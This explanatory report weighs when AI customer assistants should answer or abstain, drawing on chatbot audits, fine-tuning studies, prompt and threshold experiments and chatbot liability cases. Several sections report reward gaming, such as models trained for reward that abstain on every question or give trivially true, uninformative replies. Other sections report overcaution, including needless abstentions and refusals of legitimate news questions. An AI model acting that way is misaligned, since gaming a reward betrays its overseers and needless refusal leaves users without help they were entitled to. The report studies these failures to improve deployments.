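The instruction turned 200 hand-offs into 40 right answers and 160 wrong ones. On the retailer's earlier estimates (£5 saved by a right answer, £15 lost to a wrong one), the assistant's work was worth £2,600 in week 1 and £400 in week 2. Even if the errors that customers notice cost nothing, the value falls from £2,825 to £1,225. The instruction is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs less than a quarter of what a right one saves.

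The retailer can't produce the second table from its logs, because nobody has marked which answers were wrong. Someone who knows the products can estimate the figures by checking a random sample of contained conversations. In this example the checker would find about 6 wrong answers per 100 in week 1 and 18 per 100 in week 2, so a sample of a few hundred would show the difference clearly. The retailer could also match conversations to later returns and rejected claims, but that takes longer.

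### Audits of public assistants

Outsiders can't inspect a retailer's logs, but several organisations regularly test public chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. It sorts the replies by whether they repeat the claim, debunk it or give no answer. The table combines NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), its June 2025 report and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

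| Edition | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it | "Fail rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

(The last two figures in each August row come from adding and subtracting the published ones.)

NewsGuard's headline finding is that the chatbots' rate of false claims nearly doubled in a year. But its monthly reports also use a "fail rate", which counts a missing answer as equal to a false one, and that rate improved from 49% to 35%. From one August to the next, missing answers fell by 31 percentage points, while debunks rose by about 14 points and false claims by about 17. With an error penalty included, that is an improvement only if the harm of repeating a false claim is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of debunking one.

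The doubling also depends on the choice of month. In July 2025 the chatbots declined to answer far less often than a year earlier, but they repeated false claims only slightly more often. NewsGuard picks new claims for each edition, so some of August's rise may have come from harder claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at more than 28%. The newest edition covers May 2026, but NewsGuard shares its results only on request.

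Some missing answers were refusals rather than an honest "I don't know". NewsGuard describes chatbots that used to cite the date their training data ended, which is an abstention, and others that refused to weigh in on sensitive topics, which is closer to a safety refusal. According to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, Gemini often declined to answer questions about the 2024 British election, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them. Gemini may have been able to answer many of the questions it declined.

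A newer test gives a better picture of current products. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the broadcaster and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false stories to six chatbots with web access in July. Half the questions were neutral ("did this happen?") and half assumed the false story was true ("why did this happen?"). The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, which meant challenging the story at the start of the reply, analysing it accurately somewhere and reaching the right conclusion. In one reply, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as a real magazine report, and only in the sixth paragraph said that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunk, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before the caveat.

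NPR also tested the AI summaries that appear above search results. Google showed one for all but three of the questions, and most of its summaries debunked the story. Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half of the questions, and most of them failed to debunk it. Leaving out the summary is a form of abstention by the product, but Bing's lower coverage didn't come with greater accuracy. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which its summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. A later audit would find fewer errors on those questions, whether or not Microsoft had changed the model.

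The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, runs a wider test of news answers with the BBC. In October 2025 they reported that 45% of AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and EBU (2025) reports major inaccuracies in 20% of answers. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the study in July. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares the study with a BBC test from February 2025 and reports that significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, apparently on the BBC's own questions.

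A toolkit that accompanies the study, also by the EBU and BBC, lists both "refusal to answer legitimate news questions" and "over-confident tone" as faults. Counting both is a sound way to judge an assistant, but the 45% figure combines many kinds of problem, so readers can't tell from it whether an assistant reduced one fault by committing more of the other.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun publishing a benchmark that directly scores how chatbots express uncertainty. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the results of asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. One of the five criteria, transparency, includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. But several gave one answer for the whole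 UK when the rules differ between its four nations, and some presented outdated information as current. These chatbots left out caveats that a reader needed, as a filter does when it deletes "usually" from a delivery estimate.

None of these audits can separate the effect of an operator's rules from that of a change in the model or the addition of web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that between NewsGuard's two August audits, companies got their chatbots to answer more prompts and connected them to the web. NewsGuard mainly blames the web, where propaganda sites supply false answers, but a chatbot that still declined doubtful questions would have repeated fewer false answers. Separating the causes would require putting the same questions to one version of a model, with the same search setting, with and without the rule.

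Testing a model outside its usual product is a step towards this, though companies object to it. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) sent questions directly to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT through the interface that software developers use, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI and Google both replied that this differs from how most people use their chatbots. That's a fair objection if the question is what the public sees. A retailer, however, buys its model through the same kind of interface, so for an operator these tests may be the more relevant ones. (Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate.)

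### How the penalty can reach the weights

The operator can undo the damage described so far by changing a prompt or a dashboard, but that no longer works if someone uses the results to *fine-tune* a model (train a finished model further on new examples). A provider may do this with customers' conversations if its contracts allow it, and an operator can do it to its own copy of a model.

The simplest method is to have the model imitate good conversations. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes its assistant on every conversation the dashboard marked as resolved. Week 1 supplies 745 examples, of which 700 contain a right answer and 45 a wrong one. The assistant was honest that week and no rule forbade "I don't know", but the examples exclude all 240 conversations in which it abstained, because those went to an agent. Week 2 supplies 905 examples, and 18% of them contain a wrong answer.

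An assistant trained on the human agents' correct answers instead of the hand-offs might learn the right answer about door seals, but it might also learn to answer similar questions without knowing the facts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that training on facts a model doesn't already know can make it fabricate more.

In the other common method, a developer trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which replies people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to make the first model produce replies with high predicted ratings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes earlier work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. This bias may start with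 the *annotators*, the people who compare replies for the training data, if they prefer confident text, or it could arise during the reward model's training.

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a general quality rating from 0 to 10, given by another language model, as the reward. In long replies, the share of false claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4% in the larger model and from 66.2% to 68.1% in the smaller one. In short answers, each model's error rate fell by about two percentage points. In one example, correcting a factual error in a reply raised its score by only 0.1. So rewarding general quality did little to discourage fabrication, though it didn't greatly increase it either.

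There is stronger evidence that finished assistants are overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after instruction tuning. On the MMLU exam, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised the expected calibration error by 0.13. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 0.03. Instruction tuning alone raised the error only from 0.06 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.38 for Gemma 3 4B.

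The researchers then tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed each of the four options in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The table gives the average increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer was in the assistant's part.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
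|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 16 | 8 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 11 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 22 |

Their abstract gives the increase as "up to 26%", which is close to the average for the verbal scale. Individual open models ranged from 2.5 to 46 points on that scale. Only one option can be correct, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average totals were at least 198% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and at least 135% when they appeared as the user's. The model might never have chosen most of the answers presented as its own, so the effect comes largely from where the answer appears.

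Operators can easily use this. If the retailer's code asks the assistant whether its draft reply is correct, the code should paste the draft into a new user message instead of asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. In the experiments, this reduced overconfidence without retraining, including on maths problems and open-ended questions.

Studies disagree about how instruction tuning affects models' stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues found that it generally improved the calibration of stated percentages, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it made calibration worse. One possible reason is that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked about the options a model would have rejected, where an overconfident model can make larger errors.

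None of these studies follows the whole process, from an output filter in a live product to a model retrained on the conversations that the filter let through. They show that reward models can favour confidence, that a reward for quality can increase false claims and that instruction tuning makes models overconfident, but instruction tuning changes many things besides the treatment of "I don't know". Companies may have measured the whole process privately. A researcher could do so by fine-tuning one copy of an open model on filtered replies and another on unfiltered replies to the same questions, then testing both without a filter. If the copy trained on filtered replies abstained less on questions it couldn't answer, the operator's rule would have changed the model's weights.

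### Training that credits "I don't know"

The same methods can teach a model to abstain. Chen and colleagues call their version *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, or Binary RAR. The model writes several replies to a question, and a program retrieves web pages about the subject. A second model compares each whole reply with those pages. The reply gets a reward of 1 if the second model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets 1, the same as a correct answer.

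With this reward alone, a model could get a perfect score by abstaining on everything. The training therefore also charges the model for moving away from its original behaviour. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge.

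This works because the best possible solution for a single question multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to total 100%. When $\beta$ is 0.001, as it was for the larger model, replies with a reward of 1 gain a factor of $e^{1000}$ over the rest. Wrong answers therefore disappear, while right answers and abstentions keep their original ratio.

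Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 60% of the time, answers incorrectly 38% of the time and abstains 2% of the time. After ideal training, it would answer correctly 97% of the time and abstain 3% of the time. For a hard question where the original figures are 1%, 97% and 2%, it would answer correctly 33% of the time and abstain 67% of the time. The model would abstain mainly on hard questions, even though the reward doesn't identify them. Real training falls short of this ideal, especially on questions the model hasn't seen.

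Chen and colleagues tested the larger model on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and told it to say "I don't know" when unsure. These are the results per 100 questions, worked out from the published rates:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 71 | 8 | 22.3% |
| After training | 18 | 27 | 55 | 40.2% |

Per 100 questions, the trained model gave about 2 fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones. The abstract reports "44.4% fewer" errors, but the fall is 44.4 percentage points, or 62% of the original errors. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so training had not erased its knowledge. If the trained model gets the same questions right whether or not it is allowed to abstain, only about 5% of the answers it withheld would have been correct. On GPQA,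 a harder multiple-choice science test, the model abstained on 27.5% of questions, and accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

The trained model also left doubtful claims out of longer replies. Its biographies of real people contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Average scores on ten tests of general ability stayed about the same.

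For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with a reward equal to the share of claims that the evidence supported. That version learned to write broad, trivially true statements, and its score on AlpacaEval, which tests how useful replies are, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Binary RAR had a similar problem in one test with $\beta = 0.001$, where the model earned its reward with brief, uninformative replies. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main 8-billion-parameter model did not have this problem at 0.001, perhaps because the researchers stopped training if its score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

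The retailer couldn't apply this method unchanged to its warranty text, because the reward penalises claims that contradict the text but not claims that merely lack support. If the text never mentions door seals, the claim "Your warranty covers door seals" wouldn't contradict it and would receive the full reward. The retailer would need a checker that also rejects any claim the text doesn't support.

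### When a model learns to abstain on everything

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" a reward, r, that they varied. Answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2, which gives the thresholds in the second column.

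| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering is 25%. A random guess among four options already reaches that, so neither model could gain anything by abstaining. At a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, while Qwen still answered most of them.

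The models' accuracy before training probably explains the difference. Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions when it had to answer them all, which would earn an average reward of −0.06. Always abstaining earned 0.3, a large improvement. Qwen was right on 67.5%, which would earn 0.35, so it would have lost points by always abstaining. Developers can check for this before training by comparing the reward for abstention with the model's average reward for answering everything. If the reward for abstention is higher, the model can easily improve its score by always abstaining.

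Even the successful run lost many right answers. With the option to abstain, Qwen got 65% of questions right and 27% wrong before training, and training with a reward of 0.3 lowered both figures by about 17 percentage points. That helps a retailer that loses three times as much from an error as it gains from a right answer, but makes almost no difference to one that loses only as much as it gains. The test set had only about 100 questions, so any of these figures could be off by several points.

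Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem with open-ended maths questions. Granite almost never answered these with "I don't know" before reinforcement learning and never did afterwards, because this kind of training can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. The researchers therefore first trained the model to imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, errors fell from 54% to 26%, right answers fell from 46% to 35%, and the model abstained on 39% of questions.

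They also tried labelling as "I don't know" only the questions that the model had got wrong. After the imitation stage, about 60% of the model's answers were abstentions, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this. On the maths questions, this version abstained on 44% with a reward of −0.5, on 81% with −0.25 and on 96% with 0.

Later work suggests that larger models can learn to abstain without doing so on nearly every question. In 2026, Park, Cho and Lee trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to search and abstain. It still answered many questions, and mostly abstained on ones it would have got wrong.

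The maths result also suggests that fine-tuning on filtered conversations could be hard to reverse. If abstentions became rare enough, a later reward for honesty would have almost nothing to strengthen, and the developer would first have to teach the model to say "I don't know" again. A retailer that fine-tunes its assistant can avoid this by including conversations in which a hand-off was the right outcome, roughly as often as they occur. It should then test the new version on questions the model can answer as well as ones it can't, since a model that always abstains would pass a test made up only of questions it can't answer.

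## Prompts and thresholds that let a model decline

Most operators can't retrain the model they deploy, but they can write a prompt that lets it abstain, or code that withholds its doubtful answers. Either way, they first have to decide what chance of being right an answer needs before a customer sees it. That depends on how bad a wrong answer would be compared with handing the customer over to a person.

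### The operator's cost rule

Let $H$ be the cost of handing a question to a person and $W$ the cost of a wrong answer, and treat a right answer as free. By Chow's rule, answering is cheaper than a hand-off when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > 1 - \frac{H}{W}.$$

Suppose a hand-off costs \$6 in staff time. If a wrong answer costs \$60, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs \$12, the threshold is 50%. Both thresholds follow from the earlier formula, with an error penalty of $L = W/H - 1$, which is 9 in the first case and 1 in the second.

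A ban on abstention is reasonable when a wrong answer costs no more than a hand-off, because the threshold is then zero or lower. For example, if an assistant suggests a birthday present that a customer dislikes, the customer can just ignore it. A ban can also make sense if most of the answers the model would otherwise withhold are good enough, but this is hard to achieve on factual questions. GPT-5-mini got only 9% of its forced answers to SimpleQA questions right, so with a \$6 hand-off, banning its abstentions would save money only if a wrong answer cost less than about \$6.60.

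A business without a service desk still has a hand-off cost, because a customer who gets no answer may buy elsewhere.

### What companies have paid for wrong answers

Operators can easily underestimate $W$ by counting only the apology and the follow-up call. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what else it can include. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel.

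The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C\$812.02: C\$650.88 for the difference in fares, C\$36.14 in interest and C\$125 in fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline had also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

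That award would pay for about 135 hand-offs at C\$6 each. Most wrong answers never reach a tribunal, of course. But if one wrong refund answer in 135 did, the awards alone would make the average wrong answer as expensive as a hand-off, before the company paid anyone to answer the complaints. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so nobody can tell from the decision whether a language model made the error, let alone a rule against abstaining.)

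DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case from the same year, in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered a cosmetic practice to stop its chatbot from telling consumers that its two celebrity doctors were medical specialists. The practice's website had never made that claim. When a consumer group complained, the practice added a prompt instruction and a keyword filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The court treated this as evidence that the practice could control its chatbot, and rejected the argument that the chatbot acted on its own. So an operator that filters its assistant's replies will find it hard to deny responsibility for them, although the court allowed an appeal.

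Disclaimers may give operators little legal protection. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a German ruling, reportedly preliminary, that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. If other courts agree, a model that declines to answer doubtful questions will protect its operator better than a standing note that "AI can make mistakes".

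Legislators and regulators are moving the same way. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, although DLA Piper notes that they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. Under the British guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law there can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. New Zealand's Commerce Commission published similar guidance in November. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that promises a refund policy the business doesn't offer.

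Some companies pay for their chatbots' mistakes without a court order. Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* describes a Canadian dealership whose chatbot made a costly mistake in an offer for a used car. The dealership seems to have honoured the offer because of press attention. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) adds that insurers, too, are leaving businesses to pay for policies their chatbots invent.

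The awards so far are small, and no high court has settled the question of liability. But the cases concern refunds, prices and qualifications, and customers act on what they are told about these subjects. An operator should therefore set a higher confidence threshold for answering questions about them than for answering questions about opening hours.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

The easiest way to get more abstentions is to tell the model it may say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Zong and colleagues compared this permission alone with their prompt, I-CALM, on the short factual questions in PopQA. I-CALM includes a request for the model's confidence, a scoring rule (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention) and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

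The table shows their results for GPT-5 mini, together with what 100 such questions would cost an operator whose hand-offs cost \$6.

| Approach | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost if $W$ is \$12 | Cost if $W$ is \$60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | \$638 | \$3,120 |
| Plain permission | 29% | 22% | \$503 | \$809 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | \$502 | \$1,463 |
| Hand off everything | 0% | – | \$600 | \$600 |

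When a wrong answer costs \$12, plain permission and I-CALM cost almost the same, and both are cheaper than answering every question or handing them all off. At \$60, handing off every question is cheapest, because the model still gives too many wrong answers even with the cautious prompt. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, so results should be better on a shop's routine questions.

In the second stage of the test, the researchers demanded a best guess after each abstention, which shows how many abstentions were needless. Under plain permission, GPT-5 mini answered 29 questions in 100 and abstained on the other 71. It got 22% of its answers wrong, which is about 6.4 errors. It had abstained on 87.7% of all the questions it would have got wrong, so those 6.4 errors are the remaining 12.3% of a total of about 52. About 45.5 of the 71 withheld answers would therefore have been wrong, or 64%,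 and the other 36% would have been right. With I-CALM, the same calculation gives 80% wrong and 20% right.

Other models responded very differently to the same permission to decline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%, so few that it is useless as an assistant. An operator who copies a prompt sentence that worked for another model may get either result.

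Asking for a confidence figure seems to prevent some of this excess caution. Without that request in I-CALM, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%. Removing the payoffs instead raised coverage to 76% and selective risk to 43%, while removing the principles raised them to 68% and 42%.

### Whether models do the arithmetic

Operators appear able to tell a model how much each outcome matters to them by stating payoffs in the prompt. Zong and colleagues tested this by multiplying one payoff at a time by 100. The fourth column gives the confidence above which a score-maximising model would answer.

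| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold implied | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

(The coverage figures follow from the other published rates.)

GPT-5 mini plainly did not maximise its expected score. A hundredfold penalty for errors should have stopped it from answering almost anything, but the share of questions it answered didn't change. A hundredfold reward for abstaining did reduce errors, but the model still answered 43% of questions when abstaining on all of them would have maximised its score. The reward for abstaining is thus the payoff worth adjusting, but an operator has to find the right value by experiment, because payoffs that match the real consequences of errors and abstentions won't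 produce the right threshold.

Ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping only the top ones is simpler than I-CALM and sometimes works better. When the researchers kept as many of GPT-5 mini's answers this way as I-CALM had let through, selective risk was 32%, against 36% for I-CALM. They report that I-CALM improved abstention quality (the share of would-be errors withheld minus the share of would-be right answers withheld) by an average of 28.7% over this kind of ranking. Most of that average comes from Llama, where I-CALM improved quality by 78%. The improvement was 16% for Gemini, while for GPT-5 mini quality was 8% worse with I-CALM than with ranking.

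An operator could also state the threshold directly instead of the payoffs. Moon tried this in November 2026 on 12 versions of small open models, telling them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a given figure. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
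|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding a prompt line that named "I abstain" as a possible reply raised abstention from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, even though a higher threshold calls for more caution. The models also made inconsistent decisions, such as declining a question at a low threshold but answering it at a higher one. These inconsistencies affected up to 40% of a model's questions.

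The models already abstained on 93% of questions, so they had little room to abstain more. But four other models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in this format, raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. Moon also told the small models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that test, but its abstention rate on real questions still barely changed with the threshold.

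The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though still too little at 75% and 90%. Models can also abstain too often. Moon cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, even though each question had four options and a blind guess would have had a 25% chance of being right.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can stop a model from declining. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 to abstain at stated thresholds, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered at least 93%. An operator who adds a length limit to a working prompt therefore needs to measure abstention again.

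### Letting code apply the threshold

Code can apply a confidence threshold exactly, because it only has to compare two numbers. The hard part is getting a confidence score from the model that matches how often its answers are correct.

The ten invented replies from the retailer's first test show how the threshold works once that number exists. The code withholds every answer below the threshold, and the operator records coverage and selective risk at each setting. Plotting the two against each other gives a *coverage-risk curve*. The costs below again assume a \$6 hand-off.

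| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost if $W$ is \$12 | Cost if $W$ is \$60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 0% | \$36 | \$36 |
| 50% | 80% | 25% | \$36 | \$132 |
| 0%, with forced answers | 100% | 30% | \$36 | \$180 |

At \$12 the three settings cost the same, because each step down in the threshold adds as many right answers as wrong ones, and 50% is the break-even point. At \$60 the strictest setting is clearly the cheapest.

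In practice a model's raw confidence is usually too high, so the operator first *recalibrates* it on questions with known answers. If the answers that the model scores at 95% are right only 70% of the time, the code treats 95% as 70%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* does this for Qwen3-14B by showing the model each of its answers and asking whether it is correct. If $z$ is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", the recalibrated probability is

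$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha z+\beta)}},$$

where 500 labelled trivia questions determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With a positive $\alpha$, this corrects the figures but keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't help the code tell right answers from wrong ones. To improve the order, the researchers also trained a *selector*, a modified copy of the model that learned from 8,000 labelled answers to predict which ones were right.

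The next table shows the results averaged over the 65% and 85% thresholds. The researchers did all the training and recalibration on TriviaQA, then applied the same settings to a different question set, NQ-Open.

| Score used | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 71.0% | 35.7% | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
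| Selector, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the recalibrated score did, and fewer of them were wrong. The gain was largest at the 85% threshold, where the recalibrated score released only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21%, of which 89% were right. Training three selectors took less than two hours on one machine. Twelve attempts to train the model itself to abstain with reinforcement learning took almost 24 hours and brought no consistent improvement.

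The selector missed its accuracy target on NQ-Open. At the 85% threshold, only 66% of the answers it released were correct, and an assistant that always abstained would have scored better. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, and after a partial human review the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Even so, the researchers couldn't show that the selector was worth using on the new questions.

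When Moon recalibrated a threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, it let through too many answers, but a threshold moved from PopQA to TriviaQA was merely cautious. So the retailer should be most careful when its questions get harder, for example after it launches a new range of ovens that its labelled questions don't cover. It may not need many new labels. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, 100 labelled questions gave a worse result than always abstaining, 200 gave a better one, and 2,540 improved it only a little more.

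### Guarantees and their limits

*Conformal* methods set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the retailer has 499 labelled questions and wants at most 5% of all questions to receive a wrong answer. It starts with a strict threshold and lowers it as long as no more than 24 of the 499 receive a wrong answer. The limit is 24 because (24 + 1)/(499 + 1) is 5%. The chance that the next customer gets a wrong answer is then at most 5% on average, provided customers' questions come from the same mix as the labelled ones.

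This limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the assistant abstains. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that this differs from the error rate among the answers it gives. An assistant that answers 20 questions in 100 and gets 5 wrong meets the 5% limit, but a quarter of its answers are wrong.

Zong and colleagues describe a rule that directly limits selective risk, the error rate among the questions a model answers, using an upper confidence bound on that rate. If the assistant gives 59 answers to labelled questions at some threshold and all are right, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. If the retailer compares ten thresholds and picks the best, it needs about 104 answers without an error, because each extra comparison is another chance for a threshold to do well by luck.

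Both guarantees fail if the questions change. They also hold only on average, so an assistant could meet the 5% limit overall while getting most questions about refunds wrong. An operator that sets thresholds by topic needs labelled questions for each topic.

### Gates and needless abstention

Operators without labelled questions can still make the model pass a check before it answers, like the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested such a check on eleven models, including GPT-5.5. The model first lists the pieces of information it needs to answer, then rates its confidence in each. If the average is at least 0.90, it answers using the pieces it trusts. Otherwise it abstains.

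Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Without a confidence threshold, the models reasoned step by step, answered every question and got 13.1% wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, they answered 87.6% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 8.9%. All eleven models made fewer errors with the threshold. The 0.90 isn't a real probability, though, and lower thresholds had little effect. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced the share of questions answered only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

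Most of the abstentions were needless, since on average about 69% of the withheld answers would have been right. The gate did withhold answers to riskier questions, though, as the other 31% would have been wrong, compared with 13% of answers overall. Per 100 questions, it prevented 4.2 errors and produced 12.3 abstentions, so it saves money only if a wrong answer costs at least about three times as much as a hand-off. If a hand-off costs \$6, the gate is worth using when a wrong answer costs \$60 but not when it costs \$12. It also needs three model calls per question instead of one.

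In a small test of older OpenAI models, Hintsanen found that instructions to abstain and gates outside the model led to different errors. When told to abstain if it lacked evidence, GPT-4o declined one of ten questions that its documents answered. The gate blocked none of those answers. It checked whether repeated answers agreed, whether rephrasing the question changed the answer, and how much of the answer's wording came from the documents. But when two documents contradicted each other, the gate let through seven answers out of ten, because the model consistently relied on one document. Using both methods prevented those seven errors but still produced the one needless abstention.

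### What the customer gets instead

An abstention does less harm when the assistant offers something useful in place of an answer, and the best replacement depends on where the missing information is. If the customer has it, the assistant should ask ("Which oven do you have?"). If a document may contain it, the code should search. If only the service desk can decide, the assistant should transfer the customer there. The list from Şenol's gate could help with this choice, because its low-confidence pieces show what is missing, although Şenol didn't test this use.

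Searching first is usually worthwhile because it is cheap. If a search costs 5 cents, it pays for itself when one search in 120 prevents a \$6 hand-off. After the search, the code should apply the same threshold to the new answer.

The assistant can often answer part of a question and abstain on the rest, as in the edited reply about the two-year parts warranty. To do this reliably, the code would need a separate probability for each claim in the reply. The experiments in this section used short questions with one correct answer, so they offer little evidence on how well that works.

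A hand-off should include the customer's question, what the assistant has checked and what it couldn't find, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. It should also tell the customer why the assistant can't answer. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, this explanation made people somewhat less dissatisfied.

When a model declines to answer, someone must respond to the customer. From January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). New York City proposed its own customer service rules in October. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes a public comment on them from a pharmacy customer who wasn't asking for a person but had spent more than four minutes yelling at an AI phone system just to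 leave a message.

A shop that can't staff its service desk at night could start by taking messages. If that cuts the cost of a hand-off from \$6 to \$3, and a wrong answer still costs \$12, the confidence threshold for answering rises from 50% to 75%, so the assistant should abstain more often.
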